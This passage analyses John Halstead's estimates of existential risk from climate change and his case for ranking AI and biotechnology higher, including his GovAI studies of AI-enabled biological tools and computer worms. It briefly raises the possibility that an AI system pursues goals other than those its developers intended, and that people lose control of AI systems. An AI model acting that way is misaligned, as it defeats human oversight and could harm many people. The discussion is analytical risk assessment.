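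The economic damage from climate change would partly determine how much it destabilised India and Pakistan. At 4°C of warming, the sector-by-sector models Halstead prefers give income losses of 8 to 15% in India and 8 to 9% in Pakistan, compared with a world without climate change. The most pessimistic study gives 80% for both. Halstead argues that even if the loss at 4°C were 40%, the expected loss would be only around 2%, because the chance of 4°C is about 5%.

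This calculation leaves out the damage at lower temperatures. On Halstead's preferred models, 2.5°C of warming would already cost India 4 to 8% of its income, which is still small compared with the growth he expects this century. If the pessimistic study is right, 2.5°C would halve incomes in both countries, and climate change would be much harder to call a minor influence. But he finds little evidence that economic trouble makes countries go to war. Between 1495 and 1918, the most severe wars came near the end of long economic upswings.

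### Estimating the risk

Halstead built a model to quantify this argument. He warned that such numbers can look more precise than they are, because almost no research exists on many of the inputs. But he thought they would at least help show where people disagree.

Halstead starts with the existential risk that great power war adds this century. Ord roughly estimates that without such a war, total existential risk would fall by a tenth from about 17%, or by 1.7 percentage points. Stephen Clare, who studied the question for the Forethought Foundation, puts the risk from great power war at 1 to 2%. Halstead then assumes that climate change contributes to this risk only through India's conflicts with Pakistan and China.

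For his upper estimate, he assumes that conflict between India and Pakistan accounts for 10% of the AI risk that great power war creates, 30% of the risk from engineered pandemics, and 20% of the risk from other technologies. We can combine these shares with Ord's figures if we suppose that great power war causes a tenth of each type of risk. All the risks in this table are in percentage points.

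| Type of risk | Ord's estimate | Due to great power war | India–Pakistan share | Due to India–Pakistan conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Other technologies, including unforeseen ones | 6 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.12 |
| Total | 19 | 1.9 | | 0.31 |

Halstead's upper estimate also assumes that civil conflict causes 20% of the risk of war between India and Pakistan, and that climate change causes a third of that civil conflict. Climate change would then account for about 6.7% of the 0.31 percentage points, or 0.02 percentage points, which is about 1 in 5,000. His own upper figure is 1 in 1,000, so the rest would have to come from inputs his report does not list, such as the risk of war between India and China.

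Halstead left the inputs for his best guess of 1 in 100,000 in a separate spreadsheet, so the report does not list them either, but milder assumptions can produce the same figure. Suppose great power war adds 1 percentage point of existential risk, and India's conflicts account for a tenth of that. If civil conflict causes 20% of the risk from those wars, and climate change causes 5% of the civil conflict, then climate change adds 1% × 10% × 20% × 5% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

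Halstead's best guess depends heavily on leaving out the United States, China and Russia. In the table, about 1.6 of the 1.9 percentage points of risk come from wars that do not involve India and Pakistan. If climate change caused 1% of that risk, it would add about 1 in 6,000, sixteen times his best guess, and even 0.1% would add more than his best guess.

"Difficult to see how" is not strong enough evidence to rule out a contribution that small. Halstead himself describes how one might arise. The United States and Russia backed opposing sides in the Syrian civil war, and American commandos destroyed a force of Russian mercenaries there. Researchers dispute whether drought helped to start that war, but a future war that drought did help to start could draw in the same powers.

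His upper figure is more robust. To reach 1 in 1,000, climate change would have to cause about 5% of all the existential risk from great power war. That would be surprising, because climate change seems to have little effect on the rivalry between the United States and China. But the model covers only war, so neither figure includes the simultaneous failures that worry Kemp and Futerman, or the chance that climate change prevents recovery from another disaster.

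### Halstead's criticisms of *Climate Endgame*

Halstead's report came out about two weeks after *Climate Endgame* and does not discuss it. His criticisms of the paper are all in online comments he wrote afterwards.

Halstead found two errors in the paper's use of sources. Kemp and colleagues wrote that faster economic growth could make RCP8.5, the very high emissions pathway, 35% more likely. The study they cited put the chance of exceeding that pathway at more than 35%. This mistake made the paper less alarming than its source, though he thinks the source is far too pessimistic about coal.

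They also put the chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C at 18%, citing the IPCC. Halstead pointed out that the IPCC's range implies only about a 17% chance of more than 4°C, if values above and below the range are equally likely. The chance of exceeding 4.5°C would then be lower, between 5 and 17%. He was right to correct the figure, but a chance of around 10% would still justify research on the worst cases.

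*Climate Endgame* cites work by Florian Jehn and colleagues, who say that researchers severely neglect warming of 3°C and above. Halstead's broader objection is that almost every study of climate impacts includes results for 4.4°C, as do nearly all the charts in the IPCC's report on impacts. This is a good answer if the complaint is that nobody studies harvests or floods at high temperatures, but it does not show that anyone has studied what happens when the harms combine. Halstead also says in his own report that there is much less research on warming above 5°C, and that research on climate and conflict reveals little about wars between states.

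He also accused Kemp and colleagues of relying on planetary boundaries, a disputed set of limits beyond which human pressure on the environment may become dangerous. Futerman sees some value in the idea but concedes that researchers chose the limits somewhat arbitrarily and have no clear explanation of how crossing them would lead to collapse.

*Climate Endgame* also drew criticism from Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie, who wrote to the journal that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic climate risks. Kemp and his co-authors answered, in a reply listed by CSER, that these risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. Burgess had also reviewed Halstead's report, as had Goodwin Gibbins, who co-wrote *Climate Endgame*.

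### The dispute over method

When Futerman and others complained that the report did not mention systemic or cascading risk, Halstead replied that much of it was about cascades, such as effects on harvests leading to civil conflict and then war. He asked which impacts he had missed and how a different method would change his conclusions. His critics answered that no list of separate impacts could settle the matter, because the danger comes from how the impacts interact, which nobody can predict in detail.

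Halstead also argued that many other problems weaken societies in ways that are hard to trace, including badly priced water, antibiotic resistance, housing regulation and poor monetary policy. If climate change adds between 0.01 and 1 percentage points of existential risk through cascades, he said, then each of these should too. The total would be so high that civilisation could hardly have lasted this long.

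The argument works much better against the top of that range than the bottom. A hundred independent problems that each added 1 percentage point would give a 63% chance of catastrophe. If each added 0.01 points, the total would be about 1%, which is not absurd. But 0.01 points, or 1 in 10,000, is still ten times Halstead's best guess. Critics can also reply that climate change, unlike bad housing policy, affects every country at once and lasts for millennia.

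They also objected that he had not asked any reviewer to assess his overall approach. Halstead thanks 19 reviewers, including climate scientists, economists and Cullen Hendrix, who studies climate and conflict. He paid the outside experts, went through several rounds of comments with some of them, and decided for himself when to publish. He considered this a review of his method too, since several people had looked at the whole report and could have objected to the method, though he said none had commented on it. One reviewer, the climate scientist Peter Watson, said he had checked parts of the physical science and had not really reviewed the method. Specialists who check the chapters in their own fields can catch errors there, but they have little reason to ask whether the report leaves out a danger that arises from problems in different chapters interacting.

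Futerman thinks that in this field, claiming a risk is negligible requires stronger evidence than claiming it is plausible. That standard is reasonable for deciding what to study but less helpful for deciding what to fund, because many disasters are plausible. He admits he does not know how to reconcile his approach with setting priorities.

His own research also gives a reason not to assume that dangers are always worse in combination. He studied what would happen if a nuclear war interrupted solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. Stopping it suddenly would cause rapid warming, but soot from the war would cool the planet, and he found the combination would probably be slightly less severe than the war alone.

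To make a stronger case, Halstead would need to test his estimate against several failures at once, such as poor harvests in many countries during a financial crisis and a pandemic. He would also need to include small effects on the United States, China and Russia, and ask specialists in systemic risk to review the method. His critics could study how often past shocks spread from one country or system to another, how often societies failed to recover, and how much warming raises the odds of both. They would not have to predict the exact course of a collapse, but they would need to show that the resulting risk is well above 1 in 1,000, because Halstead's range already allows for smaller risks.

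## Why Halstead puts AI ahead of climate change

Halstead thinks AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are all worse problems than climate change, and that far fewer people work on them. His upper figure for the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change is 1 in 1,000, which would be reason enough to put climate change first if no other problem were worse. He expects readers who care only about people alive today to rank the problems the same way.

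### The size of the risks

Halstead built his own estimates for climate change but took most of his figures for the other risks from forecasters and surveys. In 2022 he cited Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, whose users expected AI to outperform humans at all relevant tasks by 2042. A model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a date of 2040. In a 2017 survey of hundreds of leading AI researchers, the median answers implied about a 4% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century.

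The dates now look late, because by the end of 2026 several well-known forecasters expected AI to match the best human researchers before 2030. Others still thought full automation would take until about 2040. An earlier date leaves less time to prepare, though it does not in itself make extinction more likely.

The table lists the figures Halstead used for the other risks alongside his own estimates for climate change, which came from his models of warming and war. Synthetic biology is the engineering of organisms, including viruses.

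| Outcome | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 4% | to 2100 |
| Synthetic biology kills more than 10% of people | 7% | to 2100 |
| Synthetic biology kills more than 95% of people | 0.7% | to 2100 |
| Thermonuclear war | 8% | to 2070 |
| Climate change directly causes extinction (upper limit) | 0.001% | all time |
| Climate change indirectly causes existential catastrophe (best guess) | 0.001% | mainly this century |
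| Climate change indirectly causes existential catastrophe (upper figure) | 0.1% | mainly this century |

The 4% figure for AI is 4,000 times Halstead's best guess for indirect climate risk and 40 times his upper figure. A like-for-like comparison would show a wider gap, because the AI figure covers only extinction by 2100, whereas the indirect climate figures also include permanent collapse and the direct climate figure covers all time.

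Even if the AI researchers overstated the danger tenfold, the corrected figure of 0.4% would still be four times the upper climate figure. For climate change to match the original 4%, the cascading failures that worry Kemp and Futerman would have to add about 4 percentage points of existential risk.

The case for ranking nuclear war above climate change is weaker. A nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people without ending civilisation, and Halstead gives no separate figure for the chance that it would. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war and from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. A reader who accepts both estimates would need another reason, such as neglectedness, to rank nuclear war higher.

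Some critics accept that climate change poses a smaller direct risk but think its indirect effects make up the difference. Halstead replies that the other risks have indirect effects too, and that bigger direct risks usually have bigger ones. For example, if biotechnology let many more people make weapons of mass destruction, he would expect huge effects on the world economy and relations between states. His rule of thumb is sensible, but climate change could be an exception because it strains every country at once. Halstead also thinks anyone who wants to prevent a war between great powers would do better to work directly on relations between the countries involved.

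Others who share his ranking add that the worst effects of warming would come after 2050, by which time AI or biotechnology may have transformed the world. Climate change will not be the main problem if the new technology has gone badly wrong, and if it has gone well, people should have much better ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. On this view, climate change threatens civilisation mainly in a future where technology advances slowly. The argument has become stronger as forecasters have come to expect advanced AI sooner, although it assumes that governments would use the new tools.

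### Counting only people alive today

Halstead thinks it highly likely that his daughter will live through a nuclear war, a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, or the arrival of AI that radically alters society. While still working on the climate report, he said in a forum discussion that AI and biotechnology had a more than 20% chance of completely upending civilisation within 20 to 30 years. He had in mind outcomes as bad as world income falling by more than half from its present level. By contrast, he knew of no climate model in which average living standards fell below today's.

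That 20% was a personal judgement, not based on a model. Halstead's opponents in the discussion objected that economists leave war and mass migration out of their climate models, so the models cannot show that collapse is unlikely. In *Questions for John Halstead*, a thread of suggestions for a podcast interview, one reader of the exchange found the replies more persuasive than Halstead's argument.

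A rough count of expected deaths gives some reason to doubt his claim. With 8 billion people alive, a 4% chance of extinction amounts to 320 million deaths. A 7% chance that synthetic biology kills a tenth of humanity adds at least 56 million, ignoring any overlap. But cleaner energy would also reduce air pollution, which Founders Pledge blamed for about 5 million deaths a year. At that rate, air pollution would kill about 375 million people over the next 75 years.

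This comparison is crude because fossil fuels cause only part of the pollution, the death toll should fall as countries clean up their energy, and the average victim of extinction would lose more years of life. Still, for someone who gives no weight to future generations, AI is not thousands of times as large a problem as dirty energy. Unless that person accepts something like Halstead's 20%, the case for putting AI first has to depend largely on neglectedness.

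### Neglectedness

To show how neglected the other risks were, Halstead asked readers to imagine a world that treated climate change the same way. Only a few hundred people would think it important. Philanthropists would give a few million dollars a year instead of $10 billion, and society would spend $1 million instead of $1 trillion. The international bodies responsible would either not exist or have budgets similar to that of a McDonald's restaurant. He wrote that the other global catastrophic risks were in this position "and then some".

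The numbers cannot all be right, since society cannot spend less than its philanthropists do. Governments also spent billions of dollars a year on nuclear security and pandemic preparedness, so his comparison exaggerates how neglected those two risks were. AI has also attracted far more attention since 2022. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws covering the most advanced models, and several leading developers have published safety policies.

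Even if society now spent $10 billion a year on making AI safe, a more realistic figure, climate change would still receive a hundred times as much. If each doubling of the money spent on a problem removes about the same share of it, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the size of the problem divided by what others already spend on it. With a risk 40 times as large and a hundredth of the funding, an extra dollar would do 4,000 times as much good on AI as on climate change. If the two problems were equally large, as the count of deaths among people alive today roughly suggests, it would do 100 times as much.

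This makes the doubtful assumption that both problems are equally easy to make progress on. Engineers know how to replace a coal plant, but nobody has shown how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe. Some methods of making AI systems follow instructions also make them more useful, so safety spending can speed up the technology it is meant to control. These are good reasons to shrink AI's advantage a great deal. To reverse the ranking, though, a dollar would have to be 100 or even 4,000 times less effective, proportionally, at reducing AI risk than at reducing climate risk.

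### How good are the AI figures?

Halstead spent more than a year tracing climate risk from coal reserves to crop yields, and compared the result with a number from an opinion survey. The two methods could give different answers even for the same risk. People asked for a quick estimate of an unfamiliar risk may say a few per cent because anything smaller feels overconfident, while someone who multiplies the probabilities of a series of unlikely steps can easily get one in a million.

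One way to check for this is to use a single person's estimates for both risks. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% and from climate change at 0.1%, so his estimate for AI is 100 times as high. That ratio is much smaller than 4,000, but it leads to the same ranking.

A reader who commented on Halstead's summary of his report agreed with him but thought the arguments about AI and biotechnology were the weak part of the case. The reader said that if those arguments failed to convince people, it was almost entirely because they were not well enough grounded, and that more sophisticated work on climate change would not help.

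Halstead has expressed similar doubts. In a comment on his forum profile, he considered an AI system whose goal was to do what Barack Obama would do if he were well informed and thinking clearly. Halstead did not see why anyone should be highly confident that it would behave catastrophically. He thought a more capable system would be better at predicting what Obama would do. He added that none of the arguments he had seen supported any particular probability of catastrophe.

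The usual reply is that a system could know exactly what Obama would do and still pursue something else, because developers cannot yet be sure what goals their training has produced. Halstead's doubt is in tension with his use of the 4% figure, but it does not contradict his ranking. Rejecting the arguments for 4% would not show that the risk is as low as one in a million, and people could use AI to cause a catastrophe even if it always did what they asked. He is more definite about biotechnology. In another comment, he called the risk from cheaper gene synthesis, which could give many more people access to biological weapons, "extremely troubling" over the next 10 to 20 years.

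### Halstead's research at GovAI

At GovAI, Halstead has been doing some of the work that his 2022 comparison lacked. His paper *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* covers AI systems that scientists train on biological data to help with research and design. Most public concern had been about chatbots helping novices do what experts can already do. Halstead worried that some biological tools could make deadlier attacks possible by letting experts do things nobody can do now.

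He thought rules written for chatbots would work badly for biological tools. Regulators often identify risky chatbots by the computing power used to train them, but this may be a poor guide to how dangerous a biological tool is. When he wrote, at most three publicly known models were above the reporting threshold in a United States executive order. Many research groups in many countries build such tools, and most let anyone download them, so users can remove the safeguards. Testing the tools for danger is also risky, because a successful test could produce new knowledge about weapons.

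Halstead therefore recommended that governments regularly review the published research on existing tools and keep the results confidential. He also wanted every company that makes synthetic DNA to screen its orders, including those from privately funded laboratories. He acknowledged that future tools might help people evade the screening. He gave no probability of a catastrophe, and said nobody had published a risk assessment of these tools.

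He did estimate the cost of cyberattacks in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which covers malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves and destroy or lock up data. He and Righetti estimated that the two best-known attacks of this type, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. They think either could have cost around $100 billion with modest changes.

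The hardest step in making such a worm is developing what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", a very powerful means of breaking into widely used software. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop one with three months of full-time work. Respondents to their survey estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain the ability, and very few of them would need to be willing to use it.

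Their risk model combines how many people or states could launch an attack, how willing they would be, and how much damage would follow. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, to supply the inputs and check the results. Each survey wave had only 17 to 21 respondents. According to the model, the new capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

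They also asked respondents directly about the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. If AI gave hackers this ability, the median expert put the chance at 41%, about 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the figure without it. With the ability, expected damage from all such worms rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion for the experts, and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the superforecasters.

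Halstead and Righetti found the starting figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible. Since 2009 only two of these worms had caused more than $1 billion of damage, so the average was less than $1 billion a year. The respondents may have had a better sense of how much AI would multiply the risk than of how large it was to begin with. They also disagreed widely on which attackers to worry about and how much different safeguards would help.

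One of their forecasts was soon out of date. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in about 2031 and the median superforecaster in about 2029, though a later chapter gives the dates as about 2032 and 2030. The survey closed in January 2026. That April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits on a test where an earlier model had produced two. Anthropic initially gave it only to selected organisations that defend software, so Halstead and Righetti did not think their threshold had been met. But they found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would meet it.

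All these figures are for economic damage, and Halstead and Righetti do not estimate extinction risk. They think a single worm could feasibly cause at most about $150 billion in damage, or roughly 0.1% of the world's annual income. The sector-by-sector studies that Halstead prefers estimate that about 2.7°C of warming would cost around 2% of world income by 2100. Climate change would easily rank above AI if worms were the only danger from AI.

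The case for ranking AI higher depends on engineered pandemics and on people losing control of AI systems, either of which could kill billions of people. Halstead's team worked on both, but the publications GovAI lists on his staff page are about computer worms, the cost of cybercrime and regulating biological risks. He has not yet published a model of extinction risk from AI as detailed as his model for climate change.

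### The dispute with Émile Torres

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, Émile Torres (2022) accused longtermists of playing down the danger. Torres wrote that nobody could read Halstead, 80,000 Hours (a careers advice organisation) and similar writers "without coming away with a rosy picture of the climate crisis".

Halstead replied to a different accusation in *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*. Torres had alleged that MacAskill's book thanked five climate experts whom nobody had consulted. Halstead said that the team had consulted four of them, and that the book credited the fifth by mistake, as that person had been too busy to comment. He said the team had consulted about 106 experts in all. The *Bulletin* had asked about the allegation before publication and ran it with an editor's note. It refused to issue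 a correction, saying the note gave readers balance.

Halstead said he would answer Torres's other claims separately. A reader of the article had already answered the "rosy picture" charge by quoting Halstead's statement that climate change is "one of the most important problems in the world". The charge is hard to reconcile with Halstead's warnings that climate change may leave a significant share of low- and middle-income countries worse off than today, and that losing low ocean clouds could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people.

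Torres had a better point about MacAskill's book, for which Halstead had researched climate change. MacAskill's best guess was that even 15°C of warming would not pass the lethal limit for crops in most regions. Torres asked two researchers about this claim and their answers appear in *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022), a blog post hostile to the movement. Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, called the claim "complete nonsense". Kemp said that even 10°C would expose billions of people to sustained lethal heat, and that it was simplistic to rule out collapse just because some places could still grow food.

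Another reader of Torres pointed out that crops die at around 45 to 47°C but can lose almost their entire yield at 30 to 34°C while flowering, so the lethal limit understates the danger to farming. This is a serious objection to MacAskill's claim about farming, but it makes little difference to Halstead's ranking, because his simplest estimate of direct extinction risk already assumes that any warming above 9.6°C would cause human extinction.
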